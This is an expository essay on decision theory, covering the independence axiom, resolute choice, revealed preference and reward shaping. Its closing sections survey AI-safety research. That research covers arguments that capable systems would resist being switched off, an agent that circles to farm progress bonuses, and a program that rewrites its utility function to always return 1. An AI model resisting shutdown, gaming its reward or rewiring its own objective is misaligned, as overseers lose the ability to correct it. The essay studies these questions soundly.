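In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond argued that consistent behaviour in decision trees leads to the independence axiom. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, posted a plain-language summary, written by an AI model, that Hammond called very good. It lists five premises:

1. Only consequences matter. If two trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both, whatever the shape of the trees.
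2. The past doesn't matter. At any point in a tree, the agent chooses as it would if the part still ahead were the whole problem.
3. The agent's rule covers every possible finite tree. (The framework also assumes that the rule always accepts at least one option.)
4. A small change in the probabilities never makes an acceptable option suddenly unacceptable.
5. If the state of the world has no effect on what the agent receives, it has no effect on the agent's choice.

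The first three premises are enough to imply the independence axiom. Suppose an agent prefers A to B. In one tree, chance leads to a choice between A and B with probability p, and to C otherwise. By premise 2, the agent will choose A if it gets the choice, just as it would if C had never been possible. So its plan gives it the lottery "A with probability p, otherwise C". In a second tree, the agent chooses at the start between that lottery and "B with probability p, otherwise C". Both trees make the same lotteries achievable, so by premise 1 the agent must choose the lottery with A here too, as the independence axiom requires. Premise 3 guarantees that the agent's rule covers both trees.

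The first three premises also imply complete and transitive preferences. Adding premise 4 implies that the agent maximises the expected value of a utility function, and premise 5, with some further conditions, also gives subjective probabilities. In the discussion of Grilo's post, Anthony DiGiovanni objects that this describes how behaviour looks, not how anyone should deliberate. An agent who finds two options incomparable and picks one arbitrarily would look the same as an agent who finds them equally good.

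*Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond 2022) restates the argument in terms of regret. Hammond means regret over the consequences of a mistake that the agent could have seen in advance, not disappointment after bad luck. His example comes from Savage, who imagined a man adding a $93.85 radio to a car costing $2,134.56 because the difference seems trifling. The man then realises that if he already owned the car, he would never pay that much for a radio. Hammond shows that an agent whose behaviour avoids such mistakes in every finite tree must satisfy independence, and concludes that preferences of the kind Machina studied are irrational.

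If outcomes record only who gets the treat, the mother breaks premise 2 when she refuses a second flip. Hammond's framework allows her to include fairness in the consequences instead. But premise 3 then covers some strange decision trees, including one in which she can choose "the daughter gets it after a fair flip" for certain, without flipping anything. Nobody could build that tree, so it is hard to say what she should prefer in it.

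### Carrying out the plan

Machina rejects premise 2 for agents who violate independence. Such an agent treats a risk they have already borne as used up but still relevant. After the mother's coin has landed, she still compares complete procedures, including the branch in which the other child would have won. She therefore prefers to hand the treat to the winner and isn't tempted to do otherwise.

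The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a different reply, resolute choice, in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. Like Thoma's resolute agent, a resolute chooser sticks to the original plan even when someone starting afresh would act differently. The plan is itself a reason for the later act. *Do Dynamic-Choice "Exploitation" Arguments Justify the Standard Rationality Axioms of Decision Theory?* identifies two assumptions that McClennen questioned in arguments like Hammond's. One is separability, which corresponds to premise 2. The other is plan reduction, the assumption that a plan is worth the same as the one-stage lottery it produces.

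A resolute agent doesn't have to pay to bind itself to Thoma's hundred bets, as a sophisticated agent would. Nor can anyone exploit it by offering trades partway through, since it declines every trade that departs from its plan. Kendiukhov emphasises in *On The Independence Axiom* that Hammond's argument derives independence from the combination of keeping one's plans and ignoring the past. An agent that keeps its plans but doesn't ignore the past can avoid exploitation and still violate independence.

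Kendiukhov also describes people who maximise long-run growth as resolute choosers who violate independence, because the function they maximise changes with how wealth grows. This is less convincing. A Kelly bettor who stakes a quarter of their wealth on every toss of the tripling coin would choose the same stake by looking only at the next toss, so they don't need to stick to an earlier plan. Within any one setting, they also maximise the expected value of a single function of wealth, so their choices satisfy independence.

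Whether it makes sense to be resolute may depend on why the agent violated independence. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine a choice between giving a whole good to one person and tossing a coin between two others, in which case the winner would get slightly less of it. After the toss, giving the good to the first person would still do slightly more good. They think the decision maker should keep the promise to honour the toss, since breaking it would take away the fair chance that the other two had. But they see no similar reason for a gambler who prefers known chances to unknown ones to stick to a plan. If news during the game makes a known chance unknown, the plan no longer offers the known chance that made it attractive.

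### A couple that shares its luck

Scott Garrabrant does more than defend violations of independence as permissible. In *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*, a married couple acts as one agent in deciding where to move. Alice prefers Atlanta, Bob prefers Boston, and Bob's preference is strong enough that they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But Bob has an 80% chance of a job in California, which would be far better than Boston for him and about as good as Boston for Alice. They agree to move to Atlanta if the job falls through, because Bob's wishes already count for so much if they move to California.

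Garrabrant's rule takes the expected utility under each set of preferences and combines them with a geometric average. With two people who count equally, this gives the same ranking as multiplying their expected utilities. Suppose that Atlanta, Boston and California are worth 4, 2 and 2 to Alice and 1, 3 and 10 to Bob. With no job in prospect, Boston scores 2 × 3 = 6 and Atlanta 4 × 1 = 4. With an 80% chance of California, the plans score as follows:

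- California if possible, otherwise Atlanta: 2.4 × 8.2 = 19.68
- California if possible, otherwise Boston: 2 × 8.6 = 17.2

The couple's preference between Atlanta and Boston reverses when each city is mixed with the same chance of California, so they violate independence. An opponent might try to exploit them by waiting until the job falls through, then charging a penny to switch from Atlanta to Boston. They refuse, because they are following the policy they chose when California was still possible. Garrabrant thinks that even if they had never discussed the matter beforehand, they should ask what they would have agreed to and refuse on that basis.

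The argument for the policy is that it treats Alice fairly across all the ways things could have gone. But it leaves Bob with neither the job nor his preferred city, and he would have benefited only if he had got the job. The policy also depends on when the couple judges it. With the numbers above, they choose Atlanta if the chance of the job was more than one in nine and Boston if it was less. If Bob's chance was 10% in March and 80% in May, they will move to Boston if they judge from March and Atlanta if they judge from May, although their situation after the rejection is the same. An updateless agent needs a principled way to choose that starting point, and the example doesn't supply one.

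### What the agent maximises

The person who pays Omega maximises utility in their choice of policy, but not in the act of paying. Their outcome utility u is money, and no available policy has a higher expected u by the probabilities from before the toss. Given what they now know, however, handing over $100 lowers expected u. Alice is in the same position when she hides a low card. Neither of them violates independence when ranking policies, though an observer who saw only the later choice might think they wanted to lose money.

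If outcomes record only who gets the treat or where the couple lives, the phrase is true of the mother and the couple only when it refers to policy value. No function of those outcomes has an expected value that ranks their policies correctly. The mother would need a function whose expected value is higher for a coin flip between two equally good results than for either result. If outcomes also record how the treat was allocated, she does maximise expected outcome utility, but her u then includes the fairness of the procedure.

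To tell whether someone pays Omega because paying is the best policy or because they like paying, an observer can change the payoff in the branch that didn't happen. Suppose Omega lands tails and asks for $100 as before, but the prize for heads would have been only $50. The paying policy is now worth ½ × 50 − ½ × 100 = −$25, so someone who follows the best policy will refuse. Someone who likes giving money to Omega will still pay, because nothing about the act or its consequences has changed.

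## Defining utility as whatever is maximised

Some economists would leave it to psychologists to explain why anyone pays Omega. They define a person's utility as whatever the person's choices maximise. Under this definition, someone who follows the best policy and someone who likes paying both maximise utility, although their utility functions differ. The definition is attractive because it needs no theory of the mind. We can observe what a person buys but not how strongly the person wants it.

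### From Samuelson to "mindless economics"

The idea goes back to Paul Samuelson, who later offered his colleagues the lunchtime bet. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) recounts that in 1938 Samuelson wanted to remove the "last vestiges" of utility from economics, because economists widely thought nobody could measure it. He replaced it with a condition on purchases, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference. A shopper who buys basket A when basket B is affordable must not buy B when A is affordable.

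Suppose bread costs $2 and fish $1, and a shopper spends $9 on four loaves and one fish. One loaf and four fish would have cost only $6. The next week the prices swap, and the shopper spends $9 on one loaf and four fish, when four loaves and one fish would have cost $6. This shopper violates the axiom. No single utility function that always rises with more food can explain both purchases.

In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition to chains of purchases and showed that it then has the same implications for demand as maximising a utility function. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite list of purchases, so Samuelson's approach, which was meant to remove utility, could now be used to recover it from choices.

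Beck separates this method from two stronger claims, that economists should use no evidence except choices and that a preference is nothing more than a pattern in choices. Savage came close to the second. To him, preferring one act to another meant that the person would choose the first if only those two were available, and he rejected introspection as a way of finding out which act a person prefers.

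The game theorist Ken Binmore defends the definition in *Rational Decisions* (2009) and warns against the "causal utility fallacy" of treating an option's higher utility as the reason someone chose it. Binmore also requires a person's preferences to stay the same whatever options are available. The fox in Aesop's fable, who decides that the grapes are sour because he can't reach them, breaks this rule.

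In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) apply the definition to neuroeconomics, which uses brain measurements to study decisions. They rely on choices because "economic data come in this form" (quoted on the economics blog Noahpinion, 2015). If a utility function only summarises choices, a brain scan can't refute it, and the function provides no evidence about the brain. They imagine that drug addicts' purchases satisfy the axioms, and ridicule the idea that this would show addicts have no separate brain functions (quoted in Econlib, 2006).

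Econlib finds that argument stronger than their general defence of keeping psychology out of economics. Economists' models often contain assumptions about the probabilities people have in mind, and psychologists test those assumptions. Schipper, an economist at the University of California, Davis, makes the related objection that standard economics has content that no general choice procedure can reveal.

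### Any policy maximises something

Without further restrictions, every possible agent counts as maximising utility. For any policy, however foolish, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to a complete history if every act in it is one that the policy prescribes at that point, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy always produces a history with utility 1, however the chance events turn out, so its expected utility is 1. No history has a utility above 1, so no policy can have a higher expected utility, and the chosen policy is optimal.

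The walker's worst policy, worth 3 under her original utilities, was to take the valley and carry the umbrella only if the forecast was dry. Under the new function, that policy is worth 1, and the policy that used to be best is worth 0 because it reverses the umbrella choice after each forecast. Always carrying the umbrella in the valley is worth 0.44, the probability of a dry forecast. Every ridge policy is worth 0.

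The 1-and-0 function satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, because an agent that ranks lotteries by their average utility satisfies them whatever numbers it assigns to histories. So the axioms alone don't rule out any policy. A function that gives every history the same utility also shows this, since it makes every policy optimal, but the 1-and-0 function makes any departure from the chosen policy strictly worse.

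Economists have argued about a version of this problem. Irving Fisher wrote that "each man acts as he desires", and Alan Sweezy objected that this is circular if the act is the only evidence for the desire. Murray Rothbard replied in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* (1956) that human action is by its nature motivated, so we can legitimately infer the particular desire from the act. But even if every act has some motive, too many different motives could explain the same act. The walker who carries an umbrella only after a dry forecast may enjoy getting wet, distrust forecasters or like following that exact rule.

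### What could contradict the claim

The shopper's purchases seemed to contradict the claim that people maximise utility. There are two ways to rescue it:

- Redescribe the outcomes. A fish that costs $2 may be a different good from a fish that costs $1, perhaps because the shopper likes to serve guests something expensive.
- Let the utility function change. The shopper may have liked bread more in the first week and fish more in the second.

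Either move is enough by itself, so the claim has content only if both the outcomes and the ranking are held fixed. Outcomes must be described so that the same one can occur in more than one choice, and the agent must rank it the same way each time. Choices can then violate an axiom such as Samuelson's.

Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, state that a person's choices from finite sets of options maximise some ranking exactly when any option they pick from a set is also their pick from every smaller set that contains it. A maximiser clearly obeys this rule. To show the converse, suppose we rank x above y whenever the person picks x from the pair. If x beats y and y beats z, the person can't pick y from all three, because they would then have to pick y over x. They can't pick z either, because they would have to pick z over y. So they pick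 x, and must therefore pick x over z. The ranking thus has no cycles, and by the same rule whatever they pick from any set beats everything else in it.

With three options, there are 24 ways of making one choice from the full set and one from each pair. Only 6 of them fit a ranking. With four options, there are 20,736 ways of making one choice from every set of two or more, and only 24 fit a ranking. So the claim that someone maximises a fixed ranking of fixed options is strong, and it gets stronger as the number of options grows.

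Some people's choices violate such axioms. Binmore argues that defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma follows almost by definition, because the payoffs record that each player would defect if they knew the other's move, whichever it was. The last step is to infer that a player who doesn't know the move will also defect. This inference needs an axiom, which Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tested in 1992. Their subjects cooperated 3% of the time when told that the other player had defected, 16% when told that the other had cooperated, and 37% when told neither.

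How far should a theory let us redescribe outcomes? In *Rational Choice*, Sugden (1991) considers Cathy, who picks f over g, g over h and h over f because she regrets giving up certain options. This cycle disappears if the outcomes are "f, having given up g", "f, having given up h" and so on, which seems a fair description of what she cares about. But no one could offer her a choice between "f, having given up g" and "f, having given up h", because whichever she took, she would have given up the other one, not g or h.

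Sugden points out that Savage's proof needs such choices. To measure the utility of an outcome, Savage must be free to make it a prize in any gamble and to offer that gamble against any other. The philosopher John Broome calls this the rectangular field assumption. It makes Machina's mother hard to accommodate when the outcomes include the fairness of the coin flip. The assumption also means that the 1-and-0 function can't be a measured utility, because a history in which the walker leaves her umbrella at home can't be a prize for taking it.

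Broome treats two outcomes as different only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other. This rule stops someone from explaining away every cycle of preferences by citing an irrelevant detail, such as the day of the week. But it relies on a judgement about which preferences are rational, and we can't derive that judgement from the choices alone.

Even with fixed outcomes, a violation doesn't have to be a mistake. Sugden describes Jane, who can have either £10 for certain or £15,000 if a coin lands heads ten times in a row. She can't decide which she prefers, and she still can't when the £10 becomes £10.01, although she prefers £10.01 to £10. If being unable to decide meant being indifferent, transitivity would make her indifferent between the two certain sums. Her desires don't settle the choice, and Sugden sees no false belief or error of logic in her attitude.

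Asking what a theory implies about observable choices can also show how little of the theory those choices test. In *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, Pesendorfer examines the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin's theory that people feel gains and losses relative to what they expect to choose. For a finite set of options, the theory permits exactly the choices that a complete ranking, transitive or not, could produce. An economist who looks only at choices could therefore replace the account of loss with the statement that preferences may be intransitive. Kőszegi and Rabin would answer that the feelings of loss are real and that their theory is meant to describe them.

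### Choosing, wanting and believing

Amartya Sen attacked the definition in *Rational Fools* (1977). Economists infer a person's preference from a choice, then treat that preference as showing what makes the person better off. Both steps can be right only if people always choose what they expect to be best for themselves. Sen denied that they do, because people sometimes act from commitment, doing what they think is right even though they expect to be worse off. In his example, two boys find a large apple and a small one. One politely tells the other to choose, and is annoyed when the other takes the large apple. When asked, he says he would have taken the small one himself. His hypothetical choice implies that he got the apple he prefers, but he is plainly unhappy with it.

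Sen wrote that in this "enchanted world of definitions" a consistent egoist and a consistent altruist both appear to maximise their own utility. A defender can accept this and keep the definition by using "utility" only as a summary of choices. The definition then no longer supports the conclusion that people are selfish, or that they end up with what is best for them.

Daniel Hausman's objection applies even to this modest version. What people choose depends on what they believe as well as on what they want. Two people with different wants can make the same choice if their beliefs also differ, so a choice can't by itself determine a preference. Beck gives the case of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado. An observer who inferred that she prefers wasabi would predict her next meal badly. Rubinstein and Salant describe an employer who receives two candidates'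 files and always takes the top one, without reading either. An observer who sees the employer take candidate A's file would think that the employer prefers A, but the employer chose the file only because it was on top.

Hausman also points out that people have preferences between outcomes they never choose between. Rubinstein and Salant show this with a game in which two players each pick a or b. Both like matching on a best, matching on b second and failing to match least. A player's moves can reveal a preference for matching over not matching, given the other player's move, but not a preference for matching on a over matching on b, because neither player controls both moves. Yet the second preference is why we can say that two players stuck on b could both do better. An experimenter could offer a player a direct choice between the two results, but that would be a different choice situation.

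*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) accepts that economists need some information about beliefs, but only to describe the options. Sam's choice is described as "a spoonful of avocado" because that is what she believed she was choosing, but her preference can still be just a pattern in her choices. According to Beck, Thoma requires the description to fit what the agent believes about the options and to include any feature whose perceived presence or absence would change what the agent chooses.

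Beck objects that a feature which changes someone's choice is a feature that matters to their preferences, so Thoma has reintroduced motives under another name. The objection is not decisive, because an economist can discover that a feature matters by varying it and watching the choices, without assuming anything about why it matters. A different problem is that the second rule can remove violations. Price changed what the shopper bought, so the rule would add price to the description of each fish, and the two purchases would no longer conflict. Thoma's rules therefore preserve the behavioural meaning of "preference", but someone still has to check that the resulting descriptions recur in enough choices to be tested.

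Another objection is that this definition makes explanations of choice circular. If preferring the vegetarian dish just means choosing it, then "she chose it because she preferred it" means that she chose it because she chose it. Binmore would agree and advise against offering that explanation. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that an explanation need not name a cause. On the unificationist view, a theory explains facts by deriving many of them from a few patterns, and a single utility function that fits thousands of purchases may explain them in this way.

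Beck thinks preferences explain more if they are states of the agent that help cause its choices. Someone might drink coffee on ordinary days but tea before important meetings, to stay calm. An observer who has seen only ordinary days could fit a function that always ranks coffee higher. The function would match every choice observed so far, but it would be wrong about what produces those choices and would fail on the day of a meeting. A behaviourist who counts hypothetical choices can also say that the function is wrong. However, the observer has no evidence about those hypothetical choices yet, and must rely on some assumption about which features of the situation matter.

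Choices may also fit a utility function that plays no part in producing them. Suppose a flat-hunter takes the first acceptable flat on a list. Rubinstein and Salant show that, to an observer who ignores the list's order, the hunter looks like a maximiser who is indifferent between all acceptable flats. Acceptability is then what is maximised, but the hunter never compared the flats. The observer could have learned this from the order of the list, which is often as easy to observe as the choice.

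### From "maximised" to "good for the agent"

*Weighing Goods* (Broome, 1991) argues that even someone who always prefers what is better for them may not have a utility function that measures how good things are. Broome's premises are that a utility function represents preferences and that a self-interested person's preferences rank options by how good they are for that person. It follows that the better of two options always has the higher expected utility. It doesn't follow that twice the gain in utility is twice the gain in good, because the utility function also reflects the person's attitude to risk. To equate utility with an amount of good, an economist needs the further premise that a rational person is neutral about risks to their own good.

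Daniel Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin gave the two ideas separate names in *Back to Bentham?* (1997). Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a choice, which an observer infers from the choice. Experienced utility is how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome feels, moment by moment. The total experienced utility of an episode is the sum of these momentary feelings.

In one experiment, people held one hand in painfully cold water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 subjects chose the longer one. It contained all the pain of the shorter trial plus more, so it had lower total experienced utility but higher decision utility. People seem to judge such episodes mainly by the worst moment and the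 last one, and the longer trial ended less painfully.

Rubinstein and Salant imagine a more extreme case, in which a perfect instrument could measure a person's happiness, and the person, because of some fault in how they decide, always chooses the option that makes them least happy. Their choices are consistent, so they maximise a utility function, which is their happiness with the sign reversed. It would be absurd to use that function as a guide to their well-being.

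Gul and Pesendorfer answer that economists use "welfare" as a technical term. Pesendorfer describes their notion of welfare as "a definition, not a theory", which no evidence can disprove. It can only be replaced by another definition, and he says that neuroeconomics offers none. But total experienced utility is such a definition, although one of its faults is that people may reasonably care about more than the sum of their momentary experiences. For instance, a subject might choose the longer trial because the memory of it will be less unpleasant.

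Pesendorfer's answer also limits what economists can conclude. If welfare means whatever people choose, then "people choose what is best for their welfare" is true whatever they do, so it can't justify leaving smokers alone. Pesendorfer quotes Jonathan Gruber and Kőszegi, who study people whose plans conflict with what they later do. Such a person may decide today to quit smoking tomorrow and then smoke anyway. Both decisions are choices, so anyone who defines welfare by choice has to specify which one counts. A government may still have good reason to respect people's choices, such as the value of letting adults run their own lives, but it has to argue for that separately.

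### The same dispute about artificial agents

AI safety researchers have had a similar argument since 2018. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others had reasoned that a highly capable system would avoid choices that were certain to leave it worse off, and so would behave as if it maximised expected utility. Many of them also expected such a maximiser to gather resources and resist being switched off, because both help with almost any goal.

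Rohin Shah objected in a 2018 forum post that the first conclusion is too weak to support the second. A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to histories in which it makes the right twitches, but it has no use for money or power. To predict that a system will seek resources, one has to assume that its utility function concerns something in the world that resources help to get, and the axioms don't provide that assumption.

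Katja Grace replied in 2021 that such arguments may still describe a pressure towards goals. A system that undoes its own work because its aims conflict has some reason to resolve the conflict. This is a prediction about how a system would change, so it depends on assumptions about the system's existing aims and whether it can alter itself.

Elliott Thornley went further in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), arguing that no theorem shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid such losses. Suppose an agent prefers A to a slightly worse version, A−, but can't compare either with B. It might swap A for B and then B for A−, and end up with less than it started with. It can prevent this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has swapped A for B, it refuses to swap B for A−. Its preferences are still incomplete, so no utility function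 represents them.

Hammond's theorem doesn't contradict this, because it assumes that the past doesn't matter, whereas Thornley's agent has to remember what it turned down. Adam Bales similarly concludes in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023) that the argument from avoiding exploitation to maximising expected utility fails, but that studying the failure helps in deciding how to model advanced systems.

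Later work has made more substantive claims. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between futures of the same length, so that they don't give anything up to delay being switched off. Such agents have incomplete preferences by design. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues fixed a list of outcomes in advance, asked language models to choose between pairs of them, and fitted one utility function to each model's answers. Larger models gave fewer cyclic answers, and a single function fitted their answers better. Unlike the 1-and-0 function, these results are evidence about the models, because cyclic answers were possible.

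Some programs also actually compute a utility function. *Distinctions when Discussing Utility Functions* calls this an "operational" function and distinguishes it from a "descriptive" one, which is someone's estimate of a program's or a person's pattern of behaviour. If a route planner scores every road and picks the one with the highest score, the score is a cause of the choice, so Binmore's warning doesn't apply. Even then, the function may not represent what anyone ultimately values. One commenter on the post compares a descriptive function to a body's centre of mass, which can summarise a movement without describing the parts that moved.

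### When the definition is harmless

A simple test is to replace "utility" with "the function that fits these choices" and see whether the conclusion still follows. Suppose a supermarket fits a function to its customers' purchases and uses it to predict what they will buy when bread costs 10% more. The goods are the same and the customers' tastes have probably not changed. The prediction does not depend on why they like bread, so "utility" is a harmless name for the function. The name is also harmless in a proof that backward induction finds the best policy for a given u, because the proof works for any u.

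Suppose someone argues that an anonymous donor must be selfish because everyone maximises their own utility. If utility is defined as whatever she maximises, the premise means only that some function fits her choices. That would be just as true if she had kept the money, so it can't show that she is selfish. The conclusion follows only if "her own utility" also means her own benefit.

The case for paying Omega can go wrong in the same way. The argument "She paid, so paying must have had the highest utility for her, so it was rational" would justify refusing equally well. The disagreement is about which probabilities to use, and the definition doesn't address that.

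An economist may use "utility" to mean whatever Kelly's gambler maximises, while the gambler's circumstances stay the same. Predicting what the gambler will do when his circumstances change is harder, because the economist needs to know what he wants the money for and which later choices he expects to have.

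## Errors from treating the current maximand as the utility

### Forecasts that fail when the options change

The traveller who needs $5 for the bus shows how such a forecast can go wrong. While a stranger at the stop offers a double-or-nothing bet, the traveller's choices fit a utility of 0 for less than $2.50, 0.5 from $2.50 to just under $5, and 1 for $5 or more. Suppose a city council uses these numbers to decide how to divide $500 among 200 stranded travellers who have no money. Giving $5 each to 100 of them would get 100 people home. Giving $2.50 to all 200 should get about 100 home too, and it looks fairer, so the council does that. But it also bans street gambling, and nobody gets home, because $2.50 was worth 0.5 only as a stake in the bet.

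The function had predicted every choice correctly while the stranger was there, so more data from that period would not have revealed the problem. The correction is to start from the outcome utility (1 for having the fare, 0 otherwise), list the bets that will remain, and work backwards again. With no bets left, $2.50 is worth 0, so the council should give $5 to 100 people.

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas made the same criticism of the models governments used to plan economic policy. Economists had fitted the models' equations to past behaviour, such as how much households spend when their income rises. Lucas argued that the equations describe people's best responses to the policies they expect, so the equations change when policy changes.

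One of his examples was household spending. Suppose a household spreads its money evenly over the next ten years, and ignore interest. Its past pay rises were permanent, so whenever its yearly income rose by $1,000, its yearly spending rose by the same amount. An economist who fitted an equation to this record would expect a single $1,000 tax rebate to raise this year's spending by $1,000. The household will spend only $100 of it this year, because it still wants to spend evenly and the rebate won't come again.

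Many economists responded by trying to estimate people's preferences and the technology available to them, then computing how behaviour would change under a new policy. This also requires knowing what people expect. Travellers who haven't heard about the ban will keep treating $3 as half a bus fare. The quantities the economist holds fixed may also depend on policy. The traveller's outcome utility has its step at $5 only because that is the fare. If the fare rises to $6, forecasts based on the old step will also fail.

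### The log of the log

Someone who bets by the Kelly rule might be tempted to take a second logarithm and maximise the expected logarithm of log wealth. Extra money matters less to them the more they have, so their utility is the logarithm of wealth. The Kelly rule is to maximise the expected logarithm of whatever one is trying to grow, which they might take to be their utility.

With $100 and the tripling coin, taking the logarithm of log wealth lowers the best stake from 25% to about 20.4%. If the same person counts the same money in cents, the best stake becomes 22.5%. Switching to cents adds a constant, ln 100, to log wealth. Adding a constant to a utility function doesn't change the best stake, but adding one before taking another logarithm does. For anyone with less than one dollar, log wealth in dollars is negative and has no logarithm.

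The argument mistakenly treats two reasons for taking a logarithm as if each required its own logarithm. If the bettor's outcome utility is log wealth, its expected value already includes their whole attitude to risk. If they want the highest long-run growth, they take a logarithm because wealth multiplies from one bet to the next. Log wealth adds up across bets, and Kelly's advice for a quantity that adds up was to maximise its ordinary expected value. Both reasons therefore lead to maximising expected log wealth.

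The function ln(ln w), with w in dollars, could represent a person's preferences. That person would be slightly more cautious than a logarithmic bettor, with a relative risk aversion of 1 + 1/ln w, or about 1.22 at $100. But then ln(ln w) would be their utility function, and they would have no reason to adjust it further.

A measured utility makes the double counting easy to see. The person who was indifferent between $400 and a 70% chance of $1,000 had a utility of 0.7 for $400. If an adviser takes the square root of this person's utilities "to allow for risk", the utility of $400 becomes 0.84, and the adviser recommends $400 over an 80% chance of $1,000. But the person's indifference at 70% means that they prefer the 80% chance.

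Sometimes the stakes are in units of utility. Let u be the base-10 logarithm of wealth in dollars, so that someone with $1,000 has a utility of 3. A fair coin flip will either add 2 units, leaving them with $100,000, or take away 1, leaving them with $100. Expected utility rises from 3 to 3.5, so they should accept. In general, staking s units adds ½ × 2s − ½ × s = s/2 to expected utility, so the best stake is the largest one on offer. Staking a Kelly-style quarter of their utility would be a mistake. It also wouldn't be a definite amount, since their utility is 3 if wealth is counted in dollars but 5 if it is counted in cents.

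For someone with $1,000, staking 3 units means an even chance of ending up with $1 billion or $1. Many people might refuse that bet, and those who do have learned that their utility isn't logarithmic over that range. They should measure it again instead of applying a concave function to the one they started with.

### Scores along the way and the goal itself

Programs that learn by trial and error often learn slowly if the only reward comes at the end, so designers add bonuses for progress. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell studied when such bonuses are safe. They described an earlier program learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a target. Because it got a bonus for moving towards the target and no penalty for moving away, it learned to ride in circles near the start.

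Their solution is to choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, and to add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′. If γ = 1, the agent gains a state's Φ on arrival and loses it again on departure, so a circle earns nothing. If Φ is zero wherever a run can end, the return of every run from a given start changes by the same amount, −Φ(start). With γ below 1, the discounted terms cancel in the same way. So the ranking of policies stays as it was, whatever the environment. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: any bonus that depends on the state, the action and the next state but lacks this form will spoil the best policy in some environment.

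Suppose a robot makes two moves from a hall. It can go to the kitchen and then the garden, or to the study and then the library. It earns 4 points for entering the kitchen, 1 for the garden, 0 for the study and 8 for the library. Let Φ be zero everywhere except in the kitchen and the study.

| Scores for the two moves | Kitchen, then garden | Study, then library |
|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 4 + 1 = 5 | 0 + 8 = 8 |
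| Φ = 1 in the kitchen, 8 in the study | 5 + 0 = 5 | 8 + 0 = 8 |
| Φ = 10 in the kitchen, 0 in the study | 14 − 9 = 5 | 0 + 8 = 8 |

The step scores differ from row to row, but going to the study is always the best policy. In the last row, a robot that looked only one move ahead would pick the kitchen. In the middle row, Φ is the derived utility of each room (the points still to come), so looking one move ahead is enough, which is why a learned value function is useful. But someone who saw only the middle row's scores might conclude that the robot wants to be in the study and doesn't care about the library.

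That conclusion leads to errors when the house changes. Suppose someone locks the library, so that the study now leads to the garden. Under the original rewards, the study route is worth 1 and the kitchen route is still worth 5, so the robot should switch. The old policy and the old value function would still send it to the study. The middle row's scores would too if we attached them to rooms, since the study would earn 8 and the garden 0. To use that row correctly, we have to apply the formula to the new move from study to garden, which gives 1 − 8 = −7.

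Ng and Russell gave this kind of reason for inferring rewards from behaviour in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). They described the reward function, rather than the policy, as the most transferable definition of a task. Policies and value functions both combine what the agent wants with facts about its surroundings.

"Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning" shows that behaviour doesn't determine the reward, since even a reward of zero everywhere fits any policy. To choose among the candidates, the paper favours small rewards under which the observed policy beats its rivals by a wide margin. That is a sensible convention, but the observed behaviour doesn't show that the agent's actual reward meets it.

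Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later studied agents that choose better acts more often, with a known amount of randomness. Behaviour in one environment determines such an agent's reward only up to a shaping term like the one above, but behaviour in two sufficiently different environments can determine it up to a constant. In the house example, locking the library distinguishes the two robots, because the robot with the original rewards switches to the kitchen and the robot that values the study for itself does not.

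Inferring an agent's utility from its choices requires knowing how well it chooses. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that an agent that competently pursues a reward behaves exactly like one that has the opposite reward and always picks the worst act. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't solve the problem, because the two are about equally simple.

### Scoring a future in which the utility function has changed

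An agent that can rewrite its own program might also change its outcome utility. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016), the example is a program that earns rewards between 0 and 1 for playing legal chess moves and winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it does so depends on how it scores the future:

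- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step.
- An ignorant agent uses its present function, and assumes that it will go on choosing as it does now.
- A realistic agent also uses its present function, but predicts that its later moves will follow the new one.

Suppose later moves earn an average of 0.5 if the program still aims to win and 0.1 if it doesn't. With a discount factor of 0.9, the weights on those moves sum to 10.

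| Agent | Keeps its utility function | Switches to "always 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 |

Only the hedonistic agent has an incentive to make the switch. Everitt and colleagues prove that switching is optimal for it in every environment, since no policy can beat a score of 1 at every step. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might switch by accident. The realistic agent will not switch. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent won't replace its utility function if it judges the change by its current function and requires a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues drop the requirement of strict improvement. Their realistic agent may modify itself when it has nothing to gain, but its later choices will still be optimal by its original function.

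The hedonistic agent takes "my utility" to mean whatever it will be maximising at the time. Aesop's fox does something similar when he decides that the grapes are sour. But changing one's tastes isn't always a mistake. Someone who wants to enjoy their meals may sensibly learn to like cheap food, because their present utility function already counts future enjoyment. A realistic agent with that function would make the same change.

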